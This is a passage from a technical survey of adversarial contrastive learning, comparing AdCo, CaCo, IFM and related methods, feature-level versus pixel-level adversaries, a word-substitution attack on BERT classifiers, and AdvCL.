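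In the example from the first section, the temperature is 0.2, the positive has similarity 0.8, and the two negatives have similarities 0.3 and 0.1. The negatives' shares are 0.074 and 0.027, so their gradients are 0.37 and 0.14 times the query. A step size of 0.5 raises their similarities to 0.45 and 0.17 after rescaling, and the loss from 0.106 to about 0.20. The nearer negative gains more than twice as much similarity as the farther one.

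The pull on a negative also depends on how many other negatives are near the query. If the positive has similarity 0.8 and a single negative has similarity 0.6, that negative gets 27% of the softmax weight. If a hundred negatives have similarity 0.6, each gets only about 1%, so a lone negative is pulled about 28 times as strongly. *AdCo* presents this as an advantage because it draws negatives towards queries with few negatives nearby. An alternative loss without this property did worse in preliminary experiments.

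AdCo also addresses the problem of stale features by updating every negative at every step, whereas MoCo, with batches of 256, replaces only one in 256 of its stored vectors per step. But AdCo updates the negatives with a temperature of 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the encoder, and at 0.02 very few negatives receive a noticeable gradient from any one query. In the example, the nearer negative's share of the softmax would fall from 0.074 to about one in a hundred billion. A lone negative would need a similarity of about 0.78, almost equal to the positive's, to take a quarter of the softmax. A negative far from every query therefore stays roughly where it is. In two-dimensional plots of the trained vectors, AdCo's negatives form fewer isolated clusters than MoCo v2's, although such plots can distort distances.

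### No guarantee that training settles

*AdCo* acknowledges that no theory guarantees convergence to a saddle point, where no small change to the weights would lower the loss and no small change to the negatives would raise it. Gradient steps can fail to converge even on very simple min-max problems. Suppose one player changes $x$ to lower the product $xy$, and another changes $y$ to raise it. The solution is $x=y=0$, but alternating gradient steps of a small fixed size circle around it without getting closer.

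The usual guarantees for min-max problems require a loss that is convex in the minimising variables and concave in the maximising ones. AdCo's loss is not convex in the weights of a deep network, and for fixed queries it is convex rather than concave in the negatives. Because AdCo uses two temperatures, the encoder and the negatives also follow gradients of different functions. AdCo therefore solves its stated min-max problem only loosely.

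Solving the inner problem exactly would probably make training worse. With one query, the loss is highest when every negative coincides with that query. The encoder then has no direction in which to move the query away from the negatives, and only the pull towards the positive remains. A batch of varied queries prevents this because the negatives have to spread out among them, and taking only one ascent step per batch keeps the negatives from converging on the current queries.

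AdCo trained faster than MoCo v2. After ten epochs on ImageNet, a linear classifier on AdCo's features reached 44.4% accuracy, almost five points higher than one on MoCo v2's features. Later in training, AdCo usually matched MoCo v2's accuracy with 30 to 50 fewer epochs.

### Harder negatives without maximising a loss

Two other methods make the negatives harder without an adversary. MoCHi, from *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020), takes the stored negatives most similar to a query, mixes them with one another and with the query, and adds the mixtures to the ordinary negatives. For example, if a negative has similarity 0.3 to the query, mixing three parts of it with one part of the query gives a vector with similarity 0.55 after rescaling to unit length. Mixing two negatives can also produce a harder one. If both have similarity 0.3 to the query and are at right angles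 to each other, an equal mixture has similarity 0.42 after the same rescaling.

HCL instead draws negatives from a distribution that favours those close to the query, with a parameter β setting how strongly. It also uses an existing statistical correction for false negatives.

Mixing a negative with the query moves the negative in the same direction as AdCo's update. Unlike AdCo, however, MoCHi and HCL do not choose their negatives by maximising the contrastive loss. Qi and Shah point out that the negatives in these two methods make the task harder but are not worst cases. Neither method has a second set of parameters that training must keep in balance with the encoder.

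### Why harder negatives can hide features

Harder negatives do not improve every feature. Robinson, Sun and colleagues studied this in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), using artificial images whose contents they controlled. Their first dataset, Trifeature, contains 100,000 images that combine ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. The second, STL-digits, places copies of a handwritten digit over a photograph of an object. They use "shortcut" for an easy feature that is enough to match two views, such as the colour or the digit, and "feature suppression" for the loss of the other features.

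In 33 SimCLR encoders trained on Trifeature with different settings, a lower contrastive loss tended to go with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. The training left out the usual colour distortion so that colour stayed informative. In seven encoders trained on STL-digits, a lower loss went with fewer errors on the digits and more on the objects. An encoder with a lower contrastive loss can therefore have worse features for the intended task.

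This is possible because several different encoders can minimise the loss. Robinson and colleagues prove this for an unlimited number of negatives, assuming that each feature of the images varies independently and evenly over a sphere. An encoder that outputs only one of these features gives both views of an image the same vector and spreads different images evenly. It is then perfectly aligned and uniform, which minimises the loss, even though it discards every other feature. The assumption is strong, since a feature with few values, such as one of ten colours, cannot cover a sphere evenly. The proof shows that an encoder can suppress features and still minimise the loss, but not how often this happens.

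Making the task harder mostly changed which feature the encoder suppressed. Encoders represented colour well and shape and texture badly with a high temperature or a small β in HCL, and the reverse with a low temperature or a large β. A second proof, which suggests why, shows that an encoder that minimises the loss discards any feature shared by the positive and all the negatives, because that feature cannot help to tell them apart. Hard negatives resemble the query in the features the encoder already uses, so concentrating on them makes the encoder learn new features and suppress the old ones.

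### Shifting features along the query

Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification, or IFM, to avoid this trade-off. For each query, the adversary may move the positive and every negative by a distance of up to ε in feature space, and it chooses the moves that raise the loss most. The gradients again point along the query, whatever the other vectors are, so the best moves have a closed form:

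$$k^+\leftarrow k^+-\varepsilon q,\qquad n_j\leftarrow n_j+\varepsilon q$$

Because the query has length one, its dot product with itself is 1, so the positive's similarity falls by exactly ε and each negative's rises by ε. Unlike AdCo, IFM solves its inner maximisation exactly, computes new shifts for every query and then discards them.

In the running example with ε = 0.1, the similarities become 0.7 for the positive and 0.4 and 0.2 for the negatives. Dividing by the temperature gives 3.5, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 33.1, 7.39 and 2.72. The positive's share falls from 0.899 to 0.766, and the loss rises from 0.106 to about 0.266. IFM trains on the average of the ordinary and the shifted loss, which is 0.186 here.

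The shifted vectors don't belong to any image, so Robinson and colleagues looked up the training images with the most similar features. For the positive of one car photograph, the match at ε = 0.1 was a different car with a similar pose and colour. At ε = 0.2 the pose and colour changed, and at ε = 1 the type of vehicle changed too.

The shifted loss can also be written as

$$L_\varepsilon=\log\left(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left((s^-_j-s^+)/\tau\right)\right)$$

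This is the ordinary loss with 2ε subtracted from the positive's similarity. The factor $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ multiplies all negatives equally, so their relative weights stay the same. For any one query, IFM's gradient therefore has the same direction as InfoNCE's but is larger. The increase is greatest for queries that the encoder already handles well. The gradient becomes 2.3 times as large in the example, where the positive's share was 0.899, but would become only 1.3 times as large if the share were one third.

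Robinson and colleagues interpret IFM as removing the features the encoder currently uses, so that it has to find others. The formula supports a more modest claim, that training continues to work on image pairs that would count as nearly solved under the ordinary loss. It also shows how IFM differs from lowering the temperature, which shifts weight towards the nearest negatives.

On Trifeature, IFM with ε = 0.1 improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures (0.05, 0.2 and 0.5), averaged over three runs. Using the same ε throughout is a demanding test, because the factor on the negatives falls from 55 at the lowest temperature to 1.5 at the highest. On STL-digits, IFM slightly improved recognition of objects without harming that of digits.

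The accuracy gains on ordinary images are small. Across SimCLR and MoCo v2 on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every tested value of ε up to 0.2 improved accuracy. Training on the shifted loss alone averaged 76.0%, compared with 75.9% for the ordinary loss, so the benefit appeared only when the two were combined. Shifted features no longer have length one, but restoring their length made little difference. On CIFAR-100, MoCo v2 scored 69.0% without IFM, 70.3% with the standard form, and 70.1% and 70.2% with the two rescaled forms.

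IFM also helped on CT scans of 9,180 people in a study of chronic lung disease. With ε = 0.1, the share of variation in a breathing measure that the features could predict rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but accuracy on one of the visual grades of lung damage fell from 55.7% to 55.3%.

### Why stored positives have to cooperate

AdCo learns its negatives directly but takes its positives from the images. *CaCo* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) learns both, and keeps them in a single bank of vectors. For each query, a momentum encoder computes the features of the other view of the same image, and the bank vector most similar to those features becomes the positive. All the other vectors are negatives.

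The gradient of the loss with respect to the positive $b^+$ is

$$\nabla_{b^+}L=-\frac{1}{\tau}(1-p^+)\,q$$

where $p^+$ is the positive's share of the softmax. An adversary that raised the loss would move the positive away from the query. CaCo does the opposite and lowers the loss, which moves the positive towards the query. Wang and colleagues call these positives cooperative. The negatives, as in AdCo, still move to raise the loss.

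Cooperative positives and adversarial negatives both move towards the query, but at different rates. In the running example, the positive moves by 0.51 times the query for each unit of step size, and the two negatives by 0.37 and 0.14. The positive's rate is the sum of the negatives' rates because the shares add up to one. The same bank vector may be the positive for one query and a negative for the rest of the batch. Wang and colleagues argue that this keeps the bank from collapsing to a single point, but they do not prove it.

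If stored positives moved adversarially, each step would strengthen the next, because the factor $1-p^+$ grows as similarity falls. In the example, it is 0.10 at a similarity of 0.8, 0.45 at 0.4, and 0.86 at zero. The damage would also accumulate, because the bank keeps the displaced vector. The next time a similar query came up, CaCo would choose another vector and push that one away too. Eventually the encoder would be learning to match images to vectors unrelated to them.

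Qi and Shah state in their survey that adversarial updates to stored positives make training collapse, with accuracy close to zero in later tasks. They credit this result to CaCo, which Qi co-wrote. The CaCo paper gives a gradient-based argument for the collapse, but its published comparisons include no run with adversarial positives. The argument is convincing, but the evidence for near-zero accuracy is the survey's brief statement.

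The argument applies to positives that persist from one training step to the next. IFM also pushes the positive away from the query, and RoCL attacks a view that then serves as a positive, yet neither collapses. Both methods limit the change with a budget, discard it after the step, and start the next step from a real image. Qi and Shah propose combining AdCo's stored negatives with attacks on the pixels of one view, which would avoid storing adversarial positives, but they do not report testing this.

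### Learning false negatives

Maximising the loss moves negatives towards the queries they resemble, and the features closest to those of a cat photograph mostly come from other photographs of cats. If AdCo's 65,536 negative vectors were spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each query would have about 66 negatives from its own class, and the closest of these would be pulled towards it most strongly. Much of the encoder's training would then go into separating each query from vectors that represent the same kind of object.

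It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a learned vector has no label. One can only use the classes of the images with the most similar features. IFM raises the similarity of all negatives equally, so it neither targets false negatives nor spares them. HCL's correction addresses false negatives directly, but it relies on an estimate.

CaCo partly addresses the false-negative problem by treating the closest vector as the positive. This removes one likely false negative from the negatives and leaves perhaps 65 others. Wang and colleagues report that, after 200 epochs, the chosen positive's share of the softmax averaged just over 1.2%, up from about 0.0015% for a random choice at the start. They see the rise as a sign that the bank had learned good positives. But the positive would also have a 1.2% share if it were tied with about 80 other vectors, which is close to the expected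 number per class. CaCo may therefore still push each query away from many vectors of its own class.

A share of 1.2% also makes the factor $1-p^+$ about 0.99, so CaCo moves nearly every positive at close to full strength. Its rule of moving a positive less when it already fits the query well therefore has little effect.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

The main results reported for these methods come from different training set-ups. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-50. "Single-crop" means training used views of one size. "Symmetric" means each view in a pair served as the query in turn, giving two losses per pair.

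| Method | Set-up | Batch size | 200 epochs | 800 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | single-crop | 256 | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| MoCHi | single-crop | 512 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| AdCo | single-crop | 256 | 68.6 | 72.8 |
| MoCo v2 | single-crop, symmetric | 256 | 70.2 | – |
| AdCo | single-crop, symmetric | 256 | 70.6 | – |
| CaCo | single-crop | 4,096 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| AdCo | multi-crop | 256 and 1,024 | 73.2 | 75.7 |
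| CaCo | multi-crop | 2,048 | – | 75.7 |

*AdCo* reports 73.2% and 75.7% in its abstract, but the later single-crop tables of Wang and colleagues list 68.2% and 72.8% for AdCo. The abstract's figures are higher mainly because they come from multi-crop training, which adds several smaller crops of each image and so gives the encoder more pairs to match. AdCo used crops of five sizes, from 224 down to 96 pixels across, which nearly doubled the GPU time per epoch. Its own single-crop results are 68.6% and 72.8%. The second matches the later table, but the first is 0.4 points higher, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

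Multi-crop training adds 4.6 points at 200 epochs, about four times AdCo's lead over MoCo v2 with single-crop training. SwAV, which has no learned negatives, reached 72.7% and 75.3% with multi-crop training, only about half a point less than AdCo. The symmetric loss also shrinks AdCo's lead over MoCo v2, to 0.4 points at 200 epochs, or 0.3 according to the figures of Wang and colleagues.

CaCo's 72.0% also comes from a symmetric loss and a large batch, so comparing it with AdCo's 68.2% overstates the value of cooperative positives. With a batch of 256, CaCo reached 70.9%, which is close to symmetric AdCo. A controlled comparison by Wang and colleagues, with batches of 1,024 images and 200 epochs, better isolates each part's contribution. Taking both the positives and the negatives from the current batch gave 70.2%. Adding a bank of adversarial negatives raised this to 70.6%, and using nearest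 neighbours from a queue as positives raised it to 70.7%. CaCo, which learns both the positives and the negatives, reached 71.3%. The bank also increased the number of negatives from 1,024 to 65,536, so the adversary may not account for all of the 0.4-point gain from adversarial negatives.

AdCo seems to work nearly as well with far fewer negatives, since cutting their number from 65,536 to 8,192 lowered its single-crop accuracy only from 68.6% to 68.4%. This fits the claim that learned negatives are more informative than stored ones, but the experiment did not include MoCo with a similarly shortened queue.

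An independent test of AdCo was less favourable. Robinson and colleagues trained several methods for 200 epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, and averaged the results over five runs. MoCo v2 scored 80.4% and IFM between 80.7% and 81.1%, but AdCo scored only 78.9%, even with the best of eight combinations of its own settings. The other settings had been tuned for MoCo v2. With the default settings for full ImageNet, AdCo scored 72.4% and MoCo v2 71.8%. Tuning changed MoCo v2's accuracy by almost nine points, while AdCo and MoCo v2 differed by less than two points under either set of settings.

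Gains can be larger on datasets other than ImageNet. MoCHi did not improve on MoCo v2 in ImageNet classification, which *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* attributes to a bias from training with hard negatives on the same dataset as the final task. On Pascal VOC, a smaller photograph dataset, 200 epochs of MoCHi matched 800 epochs of MoCo v2. AdCo's single-crop features reached a mean average precision of 93.1 in classification on Pascal VOC 2007, compared with 87.1 for MoCo v2. In object detection on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, AdCo raised the score for small objects from 20.8 to 24.1, but the score for all objects barely changed (41.8 against 42.0).

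## How feature-level and input-level adversaries differ

AdCo, CaCo and IFM are called adversarial and have the same min-max form as RoCL and ACL, but the previous section's results for these three methods are all on clean images. To judge whether such a method can also protect an encoder, it helps to ask what the adversary changes, where training measures the loss, whether the change carries over to the next training step, and whether a real attacker could make that change.

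### Sorting the methods

Qi and Shah sort methods by two of these questions. They separate input-level from feature-level adversaries, and memory-free from memory-based ones. A memory-free adversary changes one example at a time and discards the change after the training step, while a memory-based adversary keeps its changes in a shared store that training continues to update. The table gives one method for each combination.

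| Method | What changes | What the loss compares | Carried over? | Could an attacker do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | pixels | features | no | yes |
| ADIOS | pixels, by masking | pixels or features | yes, in the masking network | yes, but visibly |
| IFM | features | features | no | not normally |
| AdCo | features | features | yes, in the stored negatives | not normally |

ADIOS trains an encoder to lower the loss and a second network, which decides which parts of each image to hide, to raise it. A penalty keeps the masks from hiding everything or nothing. The masking network makes a new mask for every image but keeps its weights from step to step, so the adversary persists. This makes ADIOS the best example of an input-level adversary that carries over, although Qi and Shah class it as memory-free.

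Two other entries in the survey need correcting. It includes CaCo's update of the positives among its formulas for adversaries, but that update lowers the loss, and only CaCo's negatives are adversarial. It also lists IFM among the methods developed to resist attacks on individual inputs, but IFM's stated purpose is to stop encoders from relying on shortcuts, and the survey's table of results gives no robust accuracy for it.

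The loss function is a poor guide to whether an adversary is input-level or feature-level. RoCL measures the damage in the features but can only change pixels, so it is an input-level method. Whether an attacker could make a change depends on both the method and the system. Most systems compute the features themselves, so an attacker cannot change them directly, but an attacker could alter feature vectors that a service accepts from users' devices.

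### Why tolerating feature changes is not enough

An encoder trained to tolerate changes to features may still fail when an attacker changes the input pixels. The argument for this is our own rather than a published result, and it has three premises.

Feature-level training with IFM can make an encoder tolerate small movements of the query. All the vectors have length one, so moving the query by a distance of 0.1 changes its similarity to any other vector by at most 0.1. IFM's shifted loss with a feature budget of 0.1 is calculated for the worst case, in which the positive's similarity falls by 0.1 and every negative's rises by 0.1. That loss was 0.266 in the running example, so moving the query by up to 0.1 cannot raise the unshifted loss above 0.266. AdCo has no comparable limit, because its negatives do not stay within a fixed distance of where they started.

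The second premise concerns how far a pixel change can move the features. A change of size $\varepsilon$ can move them by up to $L\varepsilon$, where $L$, the encoder's sensitivity, is the largest distance they move per unit of pixel change. With the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR images and a sensitivity of 0.2, an attack can move the query by at most 0.1, which IFM's training covers. With a sensitivity of 2, it can move the query by up to 1.0, enough to reduce the query's similarity to its old position from 1 to 0.5. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a pixel change with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, so the sensitivity would have to stay below about 0.06 to keep the query's movement within 0.1.

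The third premise is that feature-level training puts no limit on $L$. The IFM and AdCo losses depend on the encoder only through its outputs for the training views, so two encoders that agree on all those views have the same loss, even if one changes far more steeply between the views. Random crops and colour distortions train the encoder to ignore some pixel changes, but they cover only a small part of the ways 3,072 pixel values can vary, and PGD searches the rest.

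The structure of the network and the penalty on large weights may still keep $L$ small in practice, so the argument doesn't settle whether IFM and AdCo encoders are fragile. It shows only that their success against changed features is not evidence of robustness to changed pixels. Also, as with uniformity, IFM acts on the projector's output, whereas the final classifier uses the encoder's output.

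### What the measurements say

The best test would be to measure the accuracy of frozen AdCo and IFM encoders under strong pixel attacks, but little such evidence has been published. *AdCo* evaluates its encoders on clean classification, transfer to other datasets and object detection. Qi and Shah state that AdCo is not trained to resist attacks on individual inputs, but they report no measurements of this.

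Robinson and colleagues compared IFM with the dual-stream version of ACL. IFM had higher clean accuracy under linear evaluation, and ACL had higher accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack on the pixels. This is consistent with the argument, but the researchers measured accuracy under attack after fine-tuning the networks with TRADES, which produces much of the robustness by itself. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the robustness of the frozen IFM encoder.

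In another experiment, Robinson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, picked a random target class for each training image, and applied FGSM steps of size 0.01 until the classifier predicted that class, which usually took no more than a few steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, three steps change each value by at most 0.03, just under the usual budget of 8/255. They do not report separate step counts for IFM and SimCLR, but if a few small steps can make a classifier predict an arbitrary class, it is not robust in the usual sense.

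They then used the altered images to find out what the encoders had learned. They trained a new linear classifier on these images, with the random target classes as labels, and tested it on ordinary images. The training labels look wrong to a person, so the classifier can succeed only if the tiny changes contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images. Averaged over four datasets, the classifier's accuracy was 55.5% with IFM and 56.7% with SimCLR. IFM therefore kept nearly all of the fragile pixel patterns that SimCLR uses. Its gain on clean images came from representing the more robust patterns better.

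### Feature changes that no image produces

An encoder that resists pixel attacks may still be vulnerable to feature changes. Suppose the nearest class boundary lies 0.05 from an image's feature vector, and no permitted pixel change can move the vector by more than 0.02. Every pixel attack on that image fails, but a feature-level adversary with a budget of 0.1 can cross the boundary. Training on attacked pixels would not necessarily prepare the encoder for feature vectors beyond the boundary, because no permitted change to the image produces them.

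Some modified feature vectors match no image. For example, if a positive has similarity 0.8 to the query and IFM moves it by 0.1 in the direction opposite the query, its length falls from 1 to 0.92. The network always rescales its output to length 1, so no input could produce this vector. Rescaling the vector would fix this, but there might still be no image with those features.

If a system computes its own features, failing on feature vectors that no input can produce is not a security problem. Such vectors may still help in training by making the task harder in a useful way. The converse argument therefore counts against using feature changes as a general test of robustness, but not against IFM or AdCo as ways of learning better features.

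### Pixel attacks aimed at a feature vector

Attacks that change pixels to reach a target point in feature space are still input-level attacks. Petrov and Kwiatkowska, for example, altered photographs until their features matched those of other images, and TARO does something similar during training. The attacker can reach only feature vectors that a permitted pixel change can produce, so the encoder's sensitivity limits how close the match can get.

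*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compared how closely attacked features aligned with a target and how the attacks scored on a separate measure of evidence, using six image encoders. The correlation between the two was 0.03, and an inverse relation found earlier in the study disappeared in the larger set of encoders. Six encoders are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the result is a reason not to treat alignment with the target as sufficient evidence for a broader claim about an attack.

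AMOC's attack changes pixels and starts afresh at every step, but its adversarial queue keeps the resulting feature vectors for hundreds of steps. Unlike AdCo, AMOC never updates these stored vectors to raise the loss, so they are a record of past input-level attacks rather than a feature-level adversary.

### Text, where inputs are discrete

The difference between changing inputs and changing features is more obvious with text than with images. An attacker can raise a pixel value by a small amount, but cannot move a word slightly in the direction of a gradient. The attacker can instead swap whole words or shift word embeddings, the vectors into which a language model first turns the words. The shifted vectors usually don't correspond to any words, so nobody could submit them as text.

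*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2022) changes the words of a text rather than their embeddings. According to the paper, earlier work that shifted embeddings mostly aimed at better accuracy and did not test the models against real word-swapping attacks. The method trains BERT, a pretrained language model, with a momentum encoder and a queue of negatives, as in MoCo. The positive for each text is a copy in which an attack has replaced some words.

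The attack, called Geometry, works as follows:

1. It computes the direction in which the text's feature vector would have to move to raise the contrastive loss.
2. It finds the word whose embedding has the largest gradient, and so the most influence on the loss.
3. BERT proposes replacements for that word, and the attack drops those whose meaning is too different, measured by a cosine similarity below 0.5.
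4. It tries each remaining word and keeps the one that moves the feature vector farthest along the harmful direction.
5. It repeats the process on the new text.

The fourth step matters because the largest movement may not be the most harmful. A replacement that moves the vector by 0.3 along the harmful direction and 0.4 sideways moves it by 0.5 in total. A replacement that moves it by 0.4 straight along the harmful direction does more damage, so the attack chooses that one. Geometry is an input-level attack because, although gradients with respect to embeddings and features guide the search, the result is always a text that somebody could type.

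The table shows the percentage of texts, among those the finished classifier had classified correctly, on which each of two attacks fooled it, so lower is better. AG's News contains news articles on four topics, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. TextFooler is an existing word-swapping attack that was not used in training. Back-translation is a harmless alteration that translates a text into another language and back.

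| Contrastive pretraining | Fine-tuning | AG's News, Geometry | AG's News, TextFooler | IMDB, Geometry | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | clean | 86.2 | 87.6 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| back-translation | clean | 80.6 | 84.6 | 93.3 | 96.6 |
| attacked texts | clean | 76.5 | 80.7 | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| none | adversarial | 20.7 | 25.1 | 51.4 | 75.3 |
| attacked texts | adversarial | 18.7 | 23.5 | 48.7 | 74.4 |

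Pretraining on attacked texts made the classifier harder to fool with Geometry and TextFooler, and changed clean accuracy by less than half a point. Contrastive pretraining with back-translation alone gave part of this gain, and more than half of it on AG's News under Geometry. Without adversarial fine-tuning, both attacks still succeeded on more than three quarters of the texts. Adversarial fine-tuning, which uses labels, cut their success rates to about a quarter or less on AG's News, but TextFooler still fooled the IMDB classifier about three quarters of the time. When the classifier was adversarially fine-tuned, pretraining on attacked texts lowered the success rates by only another one to three points. ACL's results on images show a similarly small gain from pretraining when the whole network is adversarially fine-tuned.

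The Geometry attack may replace up to 20 words, nearly half of an average AG's News article, which has 44. Successful attacks on AG's News replaced about a fifth of the words. On IMDB, where reviews average 292 words, successful attacks on the unprotected model replaced 3.5%. A limit on the number of replaced words therefore does not guarantee that a reader would miss the change, whereas a small limit on pixel changes usually does.

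Meng and colleagues found that the Geometry attack still fooled the AG's News classifier 55.3% of the time when the classifier trained on a fixed set of attacked articles made before fine-tuning. The rate fell to 20.7% when the attack made new examples for every batch. A classifier can learn to resist stored examples but remain vulnerable to new ones, so input-level training works better when it replaces old attacks with new ones. AdCo can keep its negatives because it updates all of them at every step.

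### Cost and scale

Input-level adversaries take more compute to train against than feature-level ones. Feature vectors go straight into the loss, so a short formula gives the gradient for each of them. Pixels enter at the start of the network, so every attack step has to run the whole network forwards and backwards. Qi and Shah compare two of these forward-and-backward passes for input-level methods with one for AdCo, but the figure of two holds only for a single FGSM step. RoCL uses seven PGD steps, so it needs eight passes.

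In reported measurements, input-level attacks slow training far more than feature-level ones. According to Robinson and colleagues, dual-stream ACL takes about six times as long per epoch as ordinary contrastive training and needs twice the memory, whereas IFM adds two lines of code and no noticeable time. *AdCo* reports 2.26 GPU-hours per epoch on ImageNet, about 7% more than the 2.12 for MoCo v2. Over 200 epochs, AdCo would take 452 GPU-hours and MoCo v2 would take 424. If ACL's factor of six also held for MoCo v2 on ImageNet, pretraining with pixel attacks would take about 2,500 GPU-hours.

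A feature-level adversary can still take a lot of computation, because the amount depends on how much of the network lies between the change and the loss. Qi and Shah describe AdPE, a method for vision transformers, as feature-level. Its adversary shifts the coordinates that encode the position of each image patch. These coordinates act inside the network, so AdPE has to use PGD, which takes extra passes through the network.

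Partly because of the computation required, most input-level methods are tested on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, while AdCo, CaCo and AdPE report clean accuracy on ImageNet. Their results therefore overlap too little to show which kind of adversary is better at both tasks.

The kind of adversary does not strictly determine its purpose. CLAE and ADIOS, for example, change inputs to improve features for clean images. In Qi and Shah's survey, a SimCLR encoder trained with ADIOS reached 93.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 91.3% without ADIOS. The survey also covers a vision transformer that learns to fill in hidden patches. Perturbing the input pixels with FGSM lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 83.5% to 83.1%, while AdPE raised it from 83.9% to 84.4% in longer training. These differences are small, but like ACL's results, they give little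 sign that small pixel attacks help on clean images.

### Combining both kinds

Qi and Shah's proposed hybrid would attack the pixels of one view while AdCo's learned negatives $n_1,\dots,n_K$ supply the competition:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{n_1,\dots,n_K}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(v+\delta;\{v'\};\{n_1,\dots,n_K\})\right]$$

Training with the pixel attack would make the encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, which AdCo alone does not do, and the negatives would keep the task hard on clean images. The pixel attack would account for most of the extra computation, since updating the negatives requires little.

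The formula does not specify whether the negatives should follow the clean queries or the attacked ones. In the running example, the nearer negative has 7% of the softmax weight for the clean query and 69% after the pixel attack described in the first section. If the negatives followed the attacked queries, this one would move more than nine times as strongly, towards the attacked query. The next pixel attack would then start with a hard negative already close by. The two adversaries could reinforce each other in this way and make training unstable, or they could crowd the negatives around the encoder's current weaknesses and neglect the rest of the feature space. Updating the negatives with clean queries would avoid the mutual reinforcement but might leave them too far from the attacked views to be useful.

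The closest tested combination is in *Revisiting Contrastive Learning through the Lens of Neighborhood Component Analysis* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2021). Their combined loss gives harder negatives more weight, as HCL does, and adds a second term in which the positive is an attacked copy of the image, as in CLAE. They report gains over several earlier methods, including HCL and CLAE, of 3–6% in clean accuracy and 4–16% in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, and of 2–3% and 3–17% on CIFAR-10.

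These results suggest that harder negatives and attacked positives need not interfere with each other, but they are weak evidence of robustness because the main comparison uses one-step FGSM with a budget of 0.002, about a sixteenth of the usual 8/255. The method only reweights negatives that come from real images, much as Yu and colleagues did when they improved RoCL. It has no second adversary that moves the negatives, so the results do not show whether training stays stable with two adversaries.

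A fair test of the full hybrid would compare four encoders: one trained without an adversary, one with pixel attacks, one with learned negatives, and one with both. All four would need the same network, number of updates and image augmentations. Freezing the encoders before testing them with AutoAttack would keep adversarial fine-tuning from hiding their differences. Measuring how far equal pixel changes move each encoder's features would test the sensitivity argument directly.

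## Whether robustness carries over to the final task

Adversarial contrastive pretraining teaches an encoder to tell individual images apart, but most users want it to tell classes apart. An encoder under attack can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. If an attack makes it match one photograph of a cat with another photograph of a cat, the pretraining task fails, but a classifier that separates cats from lorries still works. More seriously for the user, an attacked photograph can stay closer to its original than to any other image and still end up on the wrong side of the boundary between cats and dogs.

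In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues call this problem cross-task robustness transferability. It arises even when pretraining and the final task use the same images, because the task changes from matching images to classifying them.

### When a linear classifier inherits robustness

A linear classifier gives each class $a$ the score $w_a\cdot f+b_a$, where $f$ is the encoder's feature vector. The margin $m$ is the amount by which the correct class $a$ outscores a rival class $b$. If an attack can move $f$ by a distance of at most $r$, it can reduce the margin by at most $r\,\|w_a-w_b\|$. The image is therefore safe from that rival if

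$$m > r\,\|w_a-w_b\|$$

and safe altogether if this holds for every rival.

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the attack can shift the features by up to 0.3. If the weight difference has a norm of 1.2, the margin can fall by at most 0.36, so the attack cannot change the prediction. If the norm is 2, the margin could fall by 0.6, so there is no guarantee. The attack may still fail, because a shift of 0.3 succeeds only if it points within about 34° of the most harmful direction. A random shift in the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's output would almost never do so, and would typically change the margin by less than 0.03. But an attacker who knows the classifier can compute the harmful direction and look for pixel changes that move the features that way.

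Multiplying all the classifier's weights by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so only the ratio of margin to norm matters. This ratio is the distance from the feature vector to the class boundary, 0.42 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Training the linear layer on attacked images can therefore help even with a frozen encoder, because the layer can learn a boundary that the attack is less likely to push features across.

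The InfoNCE loss does not directly control the shift or the distance to the boundary. Suppose an attacked view has similarity 0.9 to its positive and 0.5 to a single negative. At a temperature of 0.2, the positive's share is 0.88, so the encoder has nearly solved the matching task. But for vectors of length one, a similarity of 0.9 means a distance of 0.45, more than the 0.42 that the classifier in the first case tolerates.

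### AdvCL: attacking the whole image and guessing classes

AdvCL, Fan and colleagues' method, changes pretraining in three ways to bring it closer to the final task. First, it attacks the original image instead of a random crop, because an attack on the finished classifier will also alter a whole image. The two random views $v$ and $v'$ stay clean, and the attacked original serves as a third view.

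Second, AdvCL adds a view that contains only fine detail. A Fourier transform splits the image $x$ into patterns of different frequencies. AdvCL deletes the lowest frequencies, about a fifth of the spectrum for a CIFAR image, and transforms the rest back into an image. Fan and colleagues chose this high-frequency view, $x_h$, because earlier work had linked high frequencies to good generalisation and to the changes that attackers make.

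Third, AdvCL guesses classes. A separate encoder, pretrained with SimCLR on ImageNet, computes a feature vector for each image, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups. The group number $c$ serves as a pseudo-label for ordinary adversarial training. With $h$ for a linear classifier on the encoder $f_\theta$, the whole problem is

$$\min_{\theta,h}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(v,v',x+\delta,x_h)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon}L_{CE}\big(h(f_\theta(x+\delta')),c\big)\right]$$

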